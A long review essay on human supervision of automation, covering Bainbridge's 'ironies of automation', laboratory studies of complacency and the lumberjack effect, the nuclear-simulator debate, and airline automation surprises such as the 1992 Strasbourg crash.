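Even a skilled and knowledgeable supervisor needs a running picture of the process. Bainbridge writes that manual operators may come to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. A supervisor who must act quickly after a failure has no time for this and must decide with minimal information. This step of the argument has the most direct support, because the furnace study shows what the picture contains and how operators use it. The evidence about early arrivals, however, is anecdotal.

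Monitoring automation is difficult even if the operator only has to call someone when it fails. Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments for the claim that nobody can pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm is therefore needed to detect failures, but then someone has to notice when the alarm itself fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

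Her final argument is a logical one. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person, using more information and more exact criteria, so no person can check in real time that it is following its rules. The supervisor can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if the company automated because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail. Bainbridge concludes that the supervisor has "an impossible task". Her argument is convincing about checking decisions but less so about checking results. A driver cannot recalculate how a car chose its steering angle but can see that it is leaving the lane. Supervision is possible in such cases, provided the bad result is visible early enough to correct.

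Bainbridge also considers the job one of the worst kinds for the people who do it, because it is boring but carries great responsibility, and it gives them no chance to maintain the abilities that the responsibility requires. At one automated plant she knew of, night-shift operators ran the process by hand unless managers were there.

### Faults that automation hides

Automation can also conceal the fault that the supervisor is supposed to find. Suppose a controller keeps the water in a tank at a set level, and the tank develops a slow leak. The controller lets in more water, so the level stays constant while the leak grows. The level begins to fall only when the inlet valve is fully open, and by then the leak is large and the controller cannot compensate any further. Bainbridge writes that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure until it is beyond control.

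She therefore wants automation to monitor for unusual movements in the process and to "fail obviously". People's performance declines gradually under strain, which engineers had counted as an advantage over machines. She advises against copying this in computers, because a gradual decline makes it harder for the supervisor to notice a failure.

An airliner incident illustrates both points. In *Ironies of Automation* (2017), a review that shares its title with Bainbridge's 1983 paper, the NTSB accident investigator Strauch describes a Boeing 747SP that lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. The uneven thrust pushed the nose to one side, and the autopilot corrected with larger and larger inputs. When it reached its limit, it sounded an alert and disengaged, and the plane went into a steep spiral dive. The plane was within seconds of hitting the sea when the forces on it pulled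 out the landing gear, which slowed it enough for the pilots to recover.

The investigators faulted the captain for not monitoring his instruments properly, and Strauch uses the case partly to show how hard it is to monitor instruments for hours. The autopilot's concealed correction explains the case at least as well. The autopilot eventually failed obviously, but too late to help the pilots much. For the advice to work, the supervisor must be able to see the correction growing long before it reaches its limit.

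### How fast the failure is

Bainbridge makes the operator's role depend on how quickly a failure develops. This ties supervision directly to coupling, since tighter coupling leaves less time.

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Shutdown is simple and cheap | The automation shuts the process down |
| The process can be left for several minutes | A person works out what is happening and shuts it down by hand |
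| There is less time than that | Rehearsed manual responses "buy time", and the automation carries out any actions that the person cannot fit in |
| The failure takes a few seconds and gives no earlier warning | A reliable automatic response, whatever it costs |

Bainbridge says that nobody should build a process if automation cannot respond reliably to its fastest failures and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Rehearsed responses work because the operator has practised them so thoroughly that there is little left to decide. They require frequent practice on a realistic simulator and enough knowledge of the system to cover every category of failure.

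Perrow also concluded that society should abandon some systems, but he based this on complexity as well as coupling. Bainbridge's rule considers mainly time, which is a weakness when failures develop slowly. The operators at Three Mile Island had more than two hours to find the open valve. Strauch describes an even slower failure, the 2010 rupture of an oil pipeline near Marshall, Michigan. Alarms sounded almost immediately in the control centre in Edmonton, Canada, but the controllers thought the flow had separated inside an intact pipe. The procedure for that problem was to raise the pressure, so they ran the pumps for almost an hour and a half in total, which forced more oil out. Supervisors who joined them agreed with the wrong diagnosis. The controllers learned of the rupture more than 17 hours after it happened, from an employee at the site. Operators may need several minutes to diagnose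 a problem, but even many hours are not enough if the information supports a plausible mistake.

A partially automated car on a motorway is hard to place in the table. A driver steering by hand can often deal with a hazard a few seconds away because they have watched the situation develop. A driver supervising the automation has the same few seconds but may know less about the traffic, if the argument about the running picture is right. Either something must keep that driver watching, or the car must respond by itself, for example by stopping.

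### Remedies and their limits

Bainbridge proposes several remedies and finds a problem with nearly all of them. To preserve manual skill, operators could control the process by hand briefly in each shift. If a company dismisses that idea, it must provide simulator practice instead. A very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need an expensive, realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. She therefore recommends teaching general strategies for solving problems, and finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. The most successful automated systems may need the largest training budgets, because their operators get the least practice at work.

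Strauch found that companies do not always follow this advice. The airline whose Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco in 2013 required pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying. The pipeline controllers had simulator training, but it had become routine and did not prepare them for the accident.

Where someone must notice a rare event quickly, Bainbridge recommends alarms and, if necessary, "alarms on alarms" to reveal when an alarm has failed. But she warns that a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. Operators may also silence an alarm that sounds too often, and according to Strauch this led to a train crash in 1987 that killed 16 people.

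Displays can show target values next to the actual ones, so that a deviation stands out. This is simple when the target is constant and harder when it changes during production. A computer could calculate the changing targets, but it could then also do the monitoring, and operators will not watch a screen if failure is very unlikely. They may also come to depend on displays that are unavailable in an emergency. Bainbridge therefore favours wiring the most important instruments directly to the process and using the computer to display finer detail.

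Two other remedies would change how the computer behaves. Designers could stage failures to keep operators alert, but then operators would stop trusting the system. They could also make the computer decide by methods, and at a speed, that a person can follow. Operators could then check its decisions, but this may rule out the most efficient method and so remove part of the reason for automating.

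Bainbridge thinks computers may be more useful for helping people than for replacing them, but the experiments she cites gave mixed results. In one, by Ephrath and Young, people performed better by hand when they had a single thing to control, but better with an autopilot in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator. This suggests that computer help is most useful when the workload is high.

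### What later accidents add

Strauch concludes that the ironies remain unresolved. The case that best matches the argument of the 1983 paper involved a cruise ship. The captain and his deputy entered the wrong sea conditions into the automatic navigation system, and the ship began to wander. They raised the limit on the ship's turns to silence the alarms, handed over to the second mate and left the bridge. The turns grew much larger within minutes. The mate switched to manual steering, but his corrections made the ship swing further each time until it leaned 24 degrees. Of the 4,454 people on board, 298 were injured.

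These are the oscillations Bainbridge predicted when an unprepared person takes over. But the case supports her claim about the running picture more than the one about fading skill. The mate had just come on watch and did not know the settings, and Strauch does not report how well he had once steered by hand.

Strauch adds that automation can hide an operator's weaknesses as well as a machine's faults. The captain of an aircraft that crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had failed two flight examinations, passing each on the second attempt. On instrument approaches he usually let the autopilot fly the path and controlled only the airspeed. He had managed this in clear weather, but in snow, relying only on his instruments, he let the aircraft slow until it stalled. Publicizing such errors does not reliably prevent them. The industry reads accident reports closely, yet in accidents in 1984,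 2009 and 2013, airline pilots failed to monitor an airspeed that they believed the automation was controlling.

Like Perrow's cases, these examples come from accidents, so they cannot show how often supervision succeeds. Strauch also reports that accidents have become rarer. In 1983, two or three major airline accidents a year were not unusual in the United States, but as of 2017 the country's most recent fatal commercial jet crash was the one in San Francisco. He credits better equipment, procedures, oversight and training. The equipment includes automated systems that warn pilots of nearby terrain and aircraft.

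This record does not refute Bainbridge, who claimed only that automation "may expand rather than eliminate problems with the human operator". Automation can prevent many accidents and still make the remaining emergencies harder for people to handle. But the record weakens the use of her paper as a general argument against automation.

### Do people need to be more predictable?

In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) accept Bainbridge's argument and extend it to training, procedures and design. They think engineers have used all three to make people behave more like reliable machine parts. But plans for how people will work never quite match how they actually work, and people adapt to make up the difference. For example, anaesthetic teams with a new monitoring system had to complete an elaborate set-up before each heart operation so that they could follow rapid changes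 in blood pressure on the display. If an organisation could eliminate this variation in how people work, its designs would no longer be usable.

Training can restrict people to a prescribed routine or extend what they can do. Hollnagel and Dekker cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a case where training of the second kind was missing. Boeing maintained that pilots of earlier 737s needed no new training, and pilots did not know about software that could push the nose down. Two fatal crashes followed. Bainbridge would probably agree with Hollnagel and Dekker, since she wanted operators to learn general strategies.

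They add that she did not explicitly address the *substitution principle*, the assumption that a machine can replace a person in one task without changing anything else. She does not use the term, but she comes close to the idea when she criticises giving each task to whichever does it better, the person or the machine. She also writes that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

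Hollnagel and Dekker do not measure how often people's adaptations help or do harm. The second mate on the cruise ship also adapted when he switched off a system that was behaving strangely, and his steering made the swings worse.

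## What laboratory experiments show about people who monitor automation

Bainbridge predicted that people would be bad at monitoring automation and at taking over from it, but she had little direct evidence. Experimenters can gather such evidence by staging the same failure for dozens of people, changing one feature of the automation and counting who notices. Most of these experiments have used small computer tasks that people can learn within a few hours.

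### The clock test

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth began this work in the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could keep an effective watch for submarines. He replaced the radar screen with a blank clock face. A pointer moved round it in small steps, one per second, and occasionally jumped two steps. Participants watched alone for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump, which happened twelve times in each half-hour. Participants missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and a little over a quarter in each of the later ones. Psychologists call this decline in detection over a watch the *vigilance decrement*.

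The result is less severe than the half-hour limit Bainbridge drew from it. Most of the decline came early, and people still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps after two hours. But that would be a poor rate for a supervisor who is the last defence against an accident.

Mackworth's clock test also involved no automation that normally did the detecting for participants, and they had no other work. *Is Something Wrong?*, a review from the US research organisation MITRE, covers experiments closer to supervision. In these, an operator who has learned to rely on an automated system must detect a failure in it, as a pilot does when monitoring an autopilot.

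### Steady automation and overreliance

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the method in detail, as used with 24 adults aged 19 to 43.

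Participants kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks, and supervised automation that monitored four gauges, all at the same time. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, a gauge's pointer drifted away from its normal position. Usually the automation detected the drift, lit a red warning and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, it gave no warning and a green "OK" light stayed on as if nothing were wrong. The participant then had ten seconds to see the drift and press a key.

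For half the participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for some of them and 9 of the 16 for the others. For the remaining participants, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. On average, both halves therefore had the same number of faults to find that the automation had missed.

The groups with steady and variable automation did not differ reliably in how many automation failures they detected in the first ten-minute block, but the variable group detected more in all eleven later blocks. After the fourth block, the variable group caught over 80 per cent of the failures, while detection in the steady group stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched off the gauge automation. The steady group improved but still did not match the variable group.

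Parasuraman and colleagues ruled out three simple explanations for the difference between the groups. The groups had detected faults equally well by hand during practice. They responded equally fast, so neither group was trading accuracy for speed. They also did equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks, so the people with variable automation had not neglected them to watch the gauges.

Surprisingly, people whose automation had constant reliability monitored it equally badly whether it caught 14 of the 16 faults or only 9, showing as much *overreliance*, or complacency, in both cases. Parasuraman and colleagues explain this using the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it and that routine reinforces the view. On this account, participants had no stable pattern to settle into when reliability kept changing. If this is right,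 a supervisor can become complacent about mediocre automation as well as excellent automation, provided it behaves consistently.

Overreliance also depended on whether people had other work. When Parasuraman and colleagues gave participants only the gauges to monitor, participants detected failures very efficiently, and variation in the automation's reliability made no difference. So people can watch for a machine's mistakes when they have nothing else to do, at least if the mistakes come every few minutes. But organisations often automate a task so that the operator can do something else.

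Two features of the experiment make its results harder to generalise. The experimenters told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges were automated, but also to catch whatever the automation missed. Both groups heard these instructions, so they cannot explain the difference between the groups, but they may partly explain the low detection rate. Failures were also extremely frequent, with even the better automation missing a fault every five minutes on average. Few organisations would keep such a system in service. The 1992 report suggests that overreliance could limit performance even with automation that is more than 99 per cent reliable, but the experiment did not test this. Rarer failures would probably be harder to catch, because people tend to miss the first failure more often than later ones.

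A companion experiment in the same report tested how people perform when they take back a task from automation. Another 24 people did the three jobs by hand for ten minutes, had one job automated for ten minutes and then resumed it, repeating this cycle four times. The researchers found no lasting drop in performance after people returned to manual control. However, each group had only six members, and the change was planned, so nobody had to recover from a failure. Ten minutes is also far too short to test Bainbridge's prediction that manual skill fades with disuse.

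### Slow decisions after a failure

The complacency experiments mainly measured whether people noticed a failure. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, measured how people performed after one. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions using rules taken from human experts. Participants' control over the decisions ranged from fully manual to fully automated. Then the expert system failed, and they had to decide for themselves.

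People with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do after the automation failed, and awareness was lower when the automation had been making the decisions. Participants could still report the basic facts of the situation, but they were worse at saying what those facts meant. The operators at Three Mile Island had a similar problem.

Endsley and Kiris considered several causes, including poor vigilance, complacency and changes in feedback. They thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information. A person choosing a route must work out how the facts bear on the choice, but can skip that step when watching a program choose. Keeping some control over decisions reduced the loss.

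Slides from 2000 by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, divide the out-of-the-loop problem into detecting that a system has failed and then understanding its state. Overreliance lengthens the time to notice a failure, and passive watching lengthens the time to diagnose it.

Endsley's follow-up with David Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), compared a larger set of automation levels in a different task, where conditions kept changing as people worked. This time situation awareness tended to rise with automation, but so did workload, which automation is supposed to reduce.

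### More help in routine work, more harm after a failure

These experiments suggest that more automation improves performance while the automation works, but leaves people less able to cope when it fails. Researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, from the saying that the higher a tree is, the harder it falls.

In 2014 the psychologists Linda Onnasch and Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 earlier experiments in a meta-analysis. Each experiment compared at least two *degrees of automation*. Automation can work at four stages, in which it gathers information, analyses it, chooses an action, or carries the action out. In a hospital, for example, a machine might flag abnormal symptoms, diagnose the illness, recommend a treatment, or deliver the drug through a pump. The researchers counted automation as higher in degree if it did more within one of these stages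 or extended to a later one.

They then calculated how closely the ranking by automation matched the ranking by results, using a measure called Kendall's tau. It compares the conditions in an experiment two at a time. If *C* is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition scored higher, and *D* is the number in which it scored lower, then, without ties,

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*).

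A value of +1 means that scores always rose with automation, and −1 means that they always fell.

| What the experimenters measured | Number of experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages fit the lumberjack effect, though the evidence is much stronger for the benefit than for the harm. People did worse after more automation in five of the nine experiments on failure. The results for situation awareness were similarly mixed, and the reduction in workload fell just short of statistical significance. Tau measures how consistently conditions follow an order, not how far apart they are, so a designer can't tell from an average of −0.34 whether the operator will need one extra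 second or one extra minute.

The harm seemed to grow most when automation went from informing people to choosing the action. In six experiments that compared automation on either side of this boundary, the average correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and her colleagues, like Endsley and Kiris, explain this by saying that choosing actions keeps people's understanding up to date. They recommend that people take some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from a failure matters. They reject the advice that a medium level of automation is best, because every increase seemed to bring some added risk.

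The figure of −0.90 is striking, but only two of those six experiments measured performance after a failure. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reported one, and the other came from the same three researchers. The location of the boundary is therefore only a plausible hypothesis, which other laboratories should test.

### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

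Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who have worked on simulator studies of nuclear operators for about twenty years, doubt that the trade-off applies to complex work. Their 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, subtitled "Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment", lists simulator studies going back to 1997. In an article from the same year, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used participants who were not students.

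Those four experiments give the lumberjack effect little support. Airline pilots performed better with more automation in routine work, as the model predicts. For air traffic controllers, the level of automation had no effect on any measure. In two experiments with military personnel, more automation either made no difference to routine performance or made it worse. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the model may predict how students do simple tasks, but that designers of safety-critical systems should not rely on it. However, only the controller experiment measured performance after the automation failed, which is far too little evidence to conclude that experts are immune to the effect.

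*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports an experiment in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computer system guided them through tests of the plant's pressure relief system, and the experimenters compared manual work with three degrees of automation. In the failure scenario, a valve did not close, much as at Three Mile Island. More automation did not reduce the crews' workload or harm their handling of the failure, but it increased their situation awareness, the opposite of what the trade-off model predicts.

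In 2020, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation).

- The valve failed, but the computer system that guided the crews did not. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, and working automation might well help people manage a broken valve.
- The measure of situation awareness asked operators which readings were important. It did not ask what those readings were, so an operator could score well without knowing whether a valve was open or closed.
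- The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.
- With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real effect on performance.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the benefit of automation with the cost.

The objection about the valve is the most serious if the question is whether the lumberjack effect exists, but it matters less to the broader question of how automation affects supervisors. Supervisors have to deal with faults in the process as well as in the automation, and for process faults the experiment gives some reason to think that automated procedures do no harm. The point about routine performance is weaker, because nobody in the dispute doubts that automation usually helps in routine work. The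 experiment had too few crews to support a confident claim that the effect is absent, but the small sample is not evidence that the effect is present.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied that they saw no reason to dismiss null results, because they suspected that any such effects outside the laboratory were trivially small. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they also addressed the objection about the valve. They argued that researchers define automation failure too narrowly or too broadly, and described three aviation events that do not fit the narrow definition. In some accidents, for example, a faulty sensor feeds false information to automation that then works as designed. Experimenters have usually staged simpler failures, in which the automation stops working or misses a fault for no visible reason.

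Their point matters in practice because an operator who knows how a system works may be able to anticipate some failures, while a participant who meets random failures in a laboratory can learn only how often they happen. But a wider definition also makes the lumberjack effect harder to test, since two experiments on "automation failure" may have little in common. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, discusses this difficulty and sees benefits in keeping several definitions.

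### Students, simple tasks or different measures?

Expertise is one possible reason the nuclear crews did not show the trade-off. Licensed operators have years of knowledge to draw on when automation stops helping, while a student may know little about the process beyond what the automation has shown. Operators also work in crews, so one person can notice what another has missed. In their meta-analysis, Onnasch and her colleagues found no sign that expertise changed the results, but they had too few experiments with experts to detect much.

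The tasks also differed. A laboratory task usually has a few variables and one correct response, so automating the decision removes most of what keeps the person involved. In a full-scale simulator, a crew using automated procedures still has alarms to interpret, other equipment to watch and colleagues to inform. Automation may free attention for understanding the plant, which would explain why awareness rose. Jamieson and Skraaning go further and cite Perrow for the view that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from one cannot predict behaviour in the other. That seems too strong, because professionals at Three Mile Island and on the ship whose second mate took over by hand misunderstood complex systems in ways that resemble the laboratory results.

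Differences in measurement may explain much of the remaining disagreement. Endsley and Kiris timed decisions after the automation had failed, while the nuclear experiment examined how crews handled a plant fault with the automation still working. The results for situation awareness may not conflict, since an operator can know better which readings matter and still lose track of their current values. The two lines of research differed in people, task and measures, so nobody can yet say which difference matters most. To find out, researchers would have to test licensed crews on a failure of the automation itself, and ask students and crews the same questions about awareness.

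Recent work has not filled this gap. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) returns to automated procedures in a simulated nuclear plant but focuses on workload and trust, neither of which can show by itself whether an operator would recover from a failure. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), a meta-analysis, describes earlier findings on drivers' workload as mixed too.

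*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a review of human oversight of AI co-authored by Onnasch, proposes separate standards for different duties. The standard for taking over from a failed system is whether the person has enough situation awareness to do so safely. Success at finding a system's errors depends on whether the errors are detectable and whether the person can act on them. The review warns that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. It offers a framework rather than new experimental evidence, but separating these duties is useful here because the complacency experiments mainly tested error-finding, while Endsley and Kiris tested takeover.

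### Do "complacency" and "situation awareness" explain anything?

In 2004 Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that terms such as "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness" are folk models that rename an error without explaining it. For example, an investigator sees that a pilot missed a warning, calls the pilot complacent, and then gives complacency as the reason the pilot missed it. Dekker and Hollnagel added that such explanations are hard to disprove and that people apply them too widely, because they fit almost any error.

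The complacency research gives some support to this charge. Parasuraman and colleagues conceded in 1992 that the term "complacency" "remains poorly defined". They quoted a NASA manual for classifying aircraft incidents, which defines complacency as "self-satisfaction" that may lead to a lack of vigilance. This definition replaces one broad word with another, and an investigator cannot observe either.

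Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that situation awareness, workload and trust are scientific concepts supported by a large body of evidence. Situation awareness is distinct from performance, since a person may understand a situation perfectly and still respond badly. Researchers can measure it separately, for instance by pausing a simulation, blanking the screens and asking what is happening. They can also derive falsifiable predictions from these concepts.

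The complacency experiments partly support both sides. Parasuraman and colleagues predicted that steady reliability would reduce detection of failures, and it did. That finding doesn't depend on the term "complacency". But they inferred complacency from the missed failures, so it cannot also explain why people missed them. An explanation would need separate evidence, such as a record of how often participants looked at the gauges.

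Endsley and Kiris provide stronger support for situation awareness than the 2014 meta-analysis does, because they measured both awareness and decision time and found that the two were related. In the meta-analysis, Onnasch and her colleagues included under "situation awareness" some experiments in which participants had failed to respond to a problem or followed wrong advice, and treated those errors as signs of low awareness. Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism is correct for these experiments, because the errors are the only evidence of the low awareness that supposedly caused them.

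The nuclear simulations then tested the concept in a way that Dekker and Hollnagel thought it would always avoid. The lumberjack model predicted that awareness would fall, but the crews' scores rose. Wickens and colleagues replied that the questionnaire had measured the wrong aspect of awareness. They had good reasons, but anyone can raise such an objection after an unwelcome result. It would be more convincing if both sides agreed on the questions before the crews entered the simulator.

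## What studies of airline pilots show about automation surprises

In most laboratory experiments on overreliance, the automation missed a fault and participants had to catch it. Airline pilots also encounter *automation surprises*, in which the automation works exactly as its designers intended but does something the pilots did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect.

### How a surprise arises

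A typical airliner's autopilot has about 25 modes, according to a 2004 Boeing paper quoted in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008), an article in a flight safety magazine. The modes differ in what they control and which targets they follow. In one mode, the aircraft holds a heading that the pilot dials in. In another, it follows a whole route, including altitudes and speeds, that the pilots have typed into a computer.

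Pilots select many mode changes themselves, but others happen automatically. For example, the autopilot changes mode when the aircraft reaches a target altitude, or when a climb is so steep that the airspeed leaves the safe range. A short text label on the main flight display then changes, and a green box briefly appears around it. A pilot who misses this change still expects the aircraft to behave as it did in the old mode.

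Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, describe a gap that opens between what the crew believes the automation will do and what it will actually do. Crews usually discover the gap when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through an altitude where it should have levelled off, and seldom from their displays. By then they may have little time to recover. Woods and Sarter find that the risk is greatest when three conditions coincide: the automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, the pilots' understanding of it has gaps, and the displays give weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

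The captain of a Boeing 737 described a typical case in a report that Rosenkrans reproduces. In December 2007 the aircraft was turning to a new heading on autopilot when it hit another plane's wake turbulence. The autopilot dropped out of the mode that follows the selected heading. Neither pilot noticed the change, or that the aircraft had turned about 70 degrees past its heading, until air traffic control corrected them.

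A surprise can also begin with a *mode error*, an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the machine's current mode. Sarter and Woods (1993) describe in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* how a mode error contributed to a 1990 crash at Bangalore, India. The pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, this also switched the autopilot into "open descent", a mode in which the engines idle and the aircraft maintains its speed by descending. The crew realised what had happened only ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to prevent the crash. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know how close the aircraft was to the previous target.

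### Strasbourg, 1992

On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. It was descending at about 3,300 feet a minute instead of about 800.

The pilots could set a descent either as an angle or as a vertical speed. They used the same knob and display window for both, and a separate button to switch between them. The window showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and a vertical speed of 3,300 feet a minute as "-33". The leading hypothesis is that the crew intended to set an angle while the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode. Sarter and Woods criticise this kind of display because pilots would say the two targets quite differently but see almost the same thing in the window.

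Trigonometry shows how far apart the two settings are:

rate of descent = ground speed × tan(angle of descent).

At 145 knots, a typical approach speed, an aircraft covers about 14,700 feet over the ground each minute. At a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, which has a tangent of 0.0577, it loses about 850 feet of altitude a minute. The descent rate at this angle stays below 1,000 feet a minute at any ground speed up to about 170 knots. Descending at 3,300 feet a minute at 145 knots corresponds to an angle of nearly 13 degrees.

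The faster descent also left the crew less time to notice the error. The aircraft began its descent at about 5,000 feet and hit the mountain at about 2,600. Losing that height takes almost three minutes at 850 feet a minute, but less than 45 seconds at 3,300.

The French commission of inquiry said in its 1993 final report that it could not determine with certainty why the rate of descent was so high. It thought it fairly probable that the crew had confused the two modes or entered the wrong value, and highly unlikely that the control panel had failed. Other accounts present the confusion as a fact, including a safety website's extract from the report, which Rosenkrans repeats.

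Whatever the cause, the crew had other signs that something was wrong. The vertical speed was about four times the correct value, the nose was unusually low and the airspeed was increasing. But the commission found that the crew had changed their approach plan late and had to correct course, prepare the aircraft for landing and begin the descent all at once. Woods and Sarter use the term "escalation principle" for this pattern, in which automation tends to need the most attention when pilots are already busiest.

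### Surveys and simulators

Nadine Sarter and David Woods first sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. About two-thirds of those who replied agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 per cent said there were still modes and features they did not understand.

Sarter and Woods also asked for examples. Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes the pilots had not commanded. Another 54 concerned trouble entering data, mostly because the airline was using three versions of the software that required slightly different formats. Many others concerned the function that calculates a descent. One crew had levelled off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, on instructions from air traffic control, but had not changed the cruising altitude in the computer. The aircraft then flew past the point where it should have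 begun to descend, and its airspeed fell from 280 to 190 knots before the pilots worked out why. When they started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 feet a minute to regain the planned path.

Only 15 per cent of the pilots replied, and those who had experienced an automation surprise may have been more likely to reply. The survey is therefore better evidence of the kinds of surprise that occur than of how many pilots experience them.

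Sarter and Woods next watched ten crews during fifteen simulator sessions as they learned to fly the 737-300. The pilots soon mastered the standard tasks, but in the later sessions they still had trouble applying what they knew to unusual situations. A pilot might be able to describe what the automatic throttle does in a normal takeoff but not work out what it would do in an aborted one.

A follow-up experiment used a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco that included the problems from the survey and the training sessions. Twenty pilots flew it one at a time, with an instructor acting as the second pilot and air traffic control. Fourteen had flown the aircraft for an average of about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training. Fewer than six of the twenty had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but more than fourteen had difficulty with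 seven of the harder tasks.

In one study, 20 pilots described how they would abort a takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle will push the power levers forward again if the pilot simply pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it first. Sixteen pilots left out this step. Four included it, but one of them was only following the standard procedure and did not know what the step was for.

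Another task was to leave the automatic approach mode quickly because of other traffic. Only three pilots could name all three ways to do this, and seven could not name any.

The experimenters also switched off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The only sign on the main display was that some indications disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

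Experience helped with some problems. Five of the six trainees at least once entered a new target and forgot to activate the mode that would follow it, compared with two of the fourteen experienced pilots. But even experienced pilots were sometimes unaware of gaps in their knowledge. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

Sarter and Woods later studied the more heavily automated Airbus A320, first by collecting its pilots' accounts of surprises and then in a full-mission simulator. Mode errors and surprises still occurred. Pilots also had more opportunities to intervene too late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods suggested that the A320's greater autonomy and tighter coupling might be the reason. Older automation did little unless a pilot told it to, so a confused pilot usually had to do something wrong to cause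 harm, whereas automation that carries out long sequences by itself can cause trouble while the pilot does nothing.

Woods and Sarter conclude from these studies that surprises result from poor coordination between people and machines, and reject "human error" and "over-automation" as explanations. They report that designers often responded to such incidents by saying that the system had performed as designed and that the pilots' behaviour had been "erratic". That description does not fit the experiment, in which most pilots did well on routine tasks but went wrong at the same few points. Careless pilots would probably have made more scattered mistakes.

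The 737 studies did not compare different displays or training courses, so it is harder to tell how much each contributes to the problem. The experiment also put situations known to catch pilots out into a single hour and relied partly on asking pilots what they would do. Two of the pilots said they would hold the power levers back by hand in the aborted takeoff "just in case", which might have worked. A 1995 simulator experiment mentioned by Rosenkrans points more directly at the displays. Researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The display announced every change in the normal way, yet 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path.

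### How often surprises happen

In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots to find out how often surprises happen in ordinary flying, which simulator studies cannot show. They estimated that each pilot experienced about three surprises a year, and one serious enough to report every one to three years. Fewer than 10 per cent of the pilots' most recent surprises had put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong altitude or speed. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and in duty periods of more than eight hours.

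The typical pilot in the Dutch survey made 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year works out at roughly one in every 110 flights. This is compatible with Boeing's finding, which Rosenkrans quotes from the 2004 paper, that pilots fail to detect 30 to 40 per cent of the mode changes on their displays. Boeing's figure describes how well the mode label works as a signal. The survey's figure describes how often a misunderstanding becomes visible, because a missed change causes a surprise only if the aircraft then does something the pilot did not expect. For example, a pilot who overlooks the new label when the autopilot levels off at the chosen altitude still expects the aircraft to level off.

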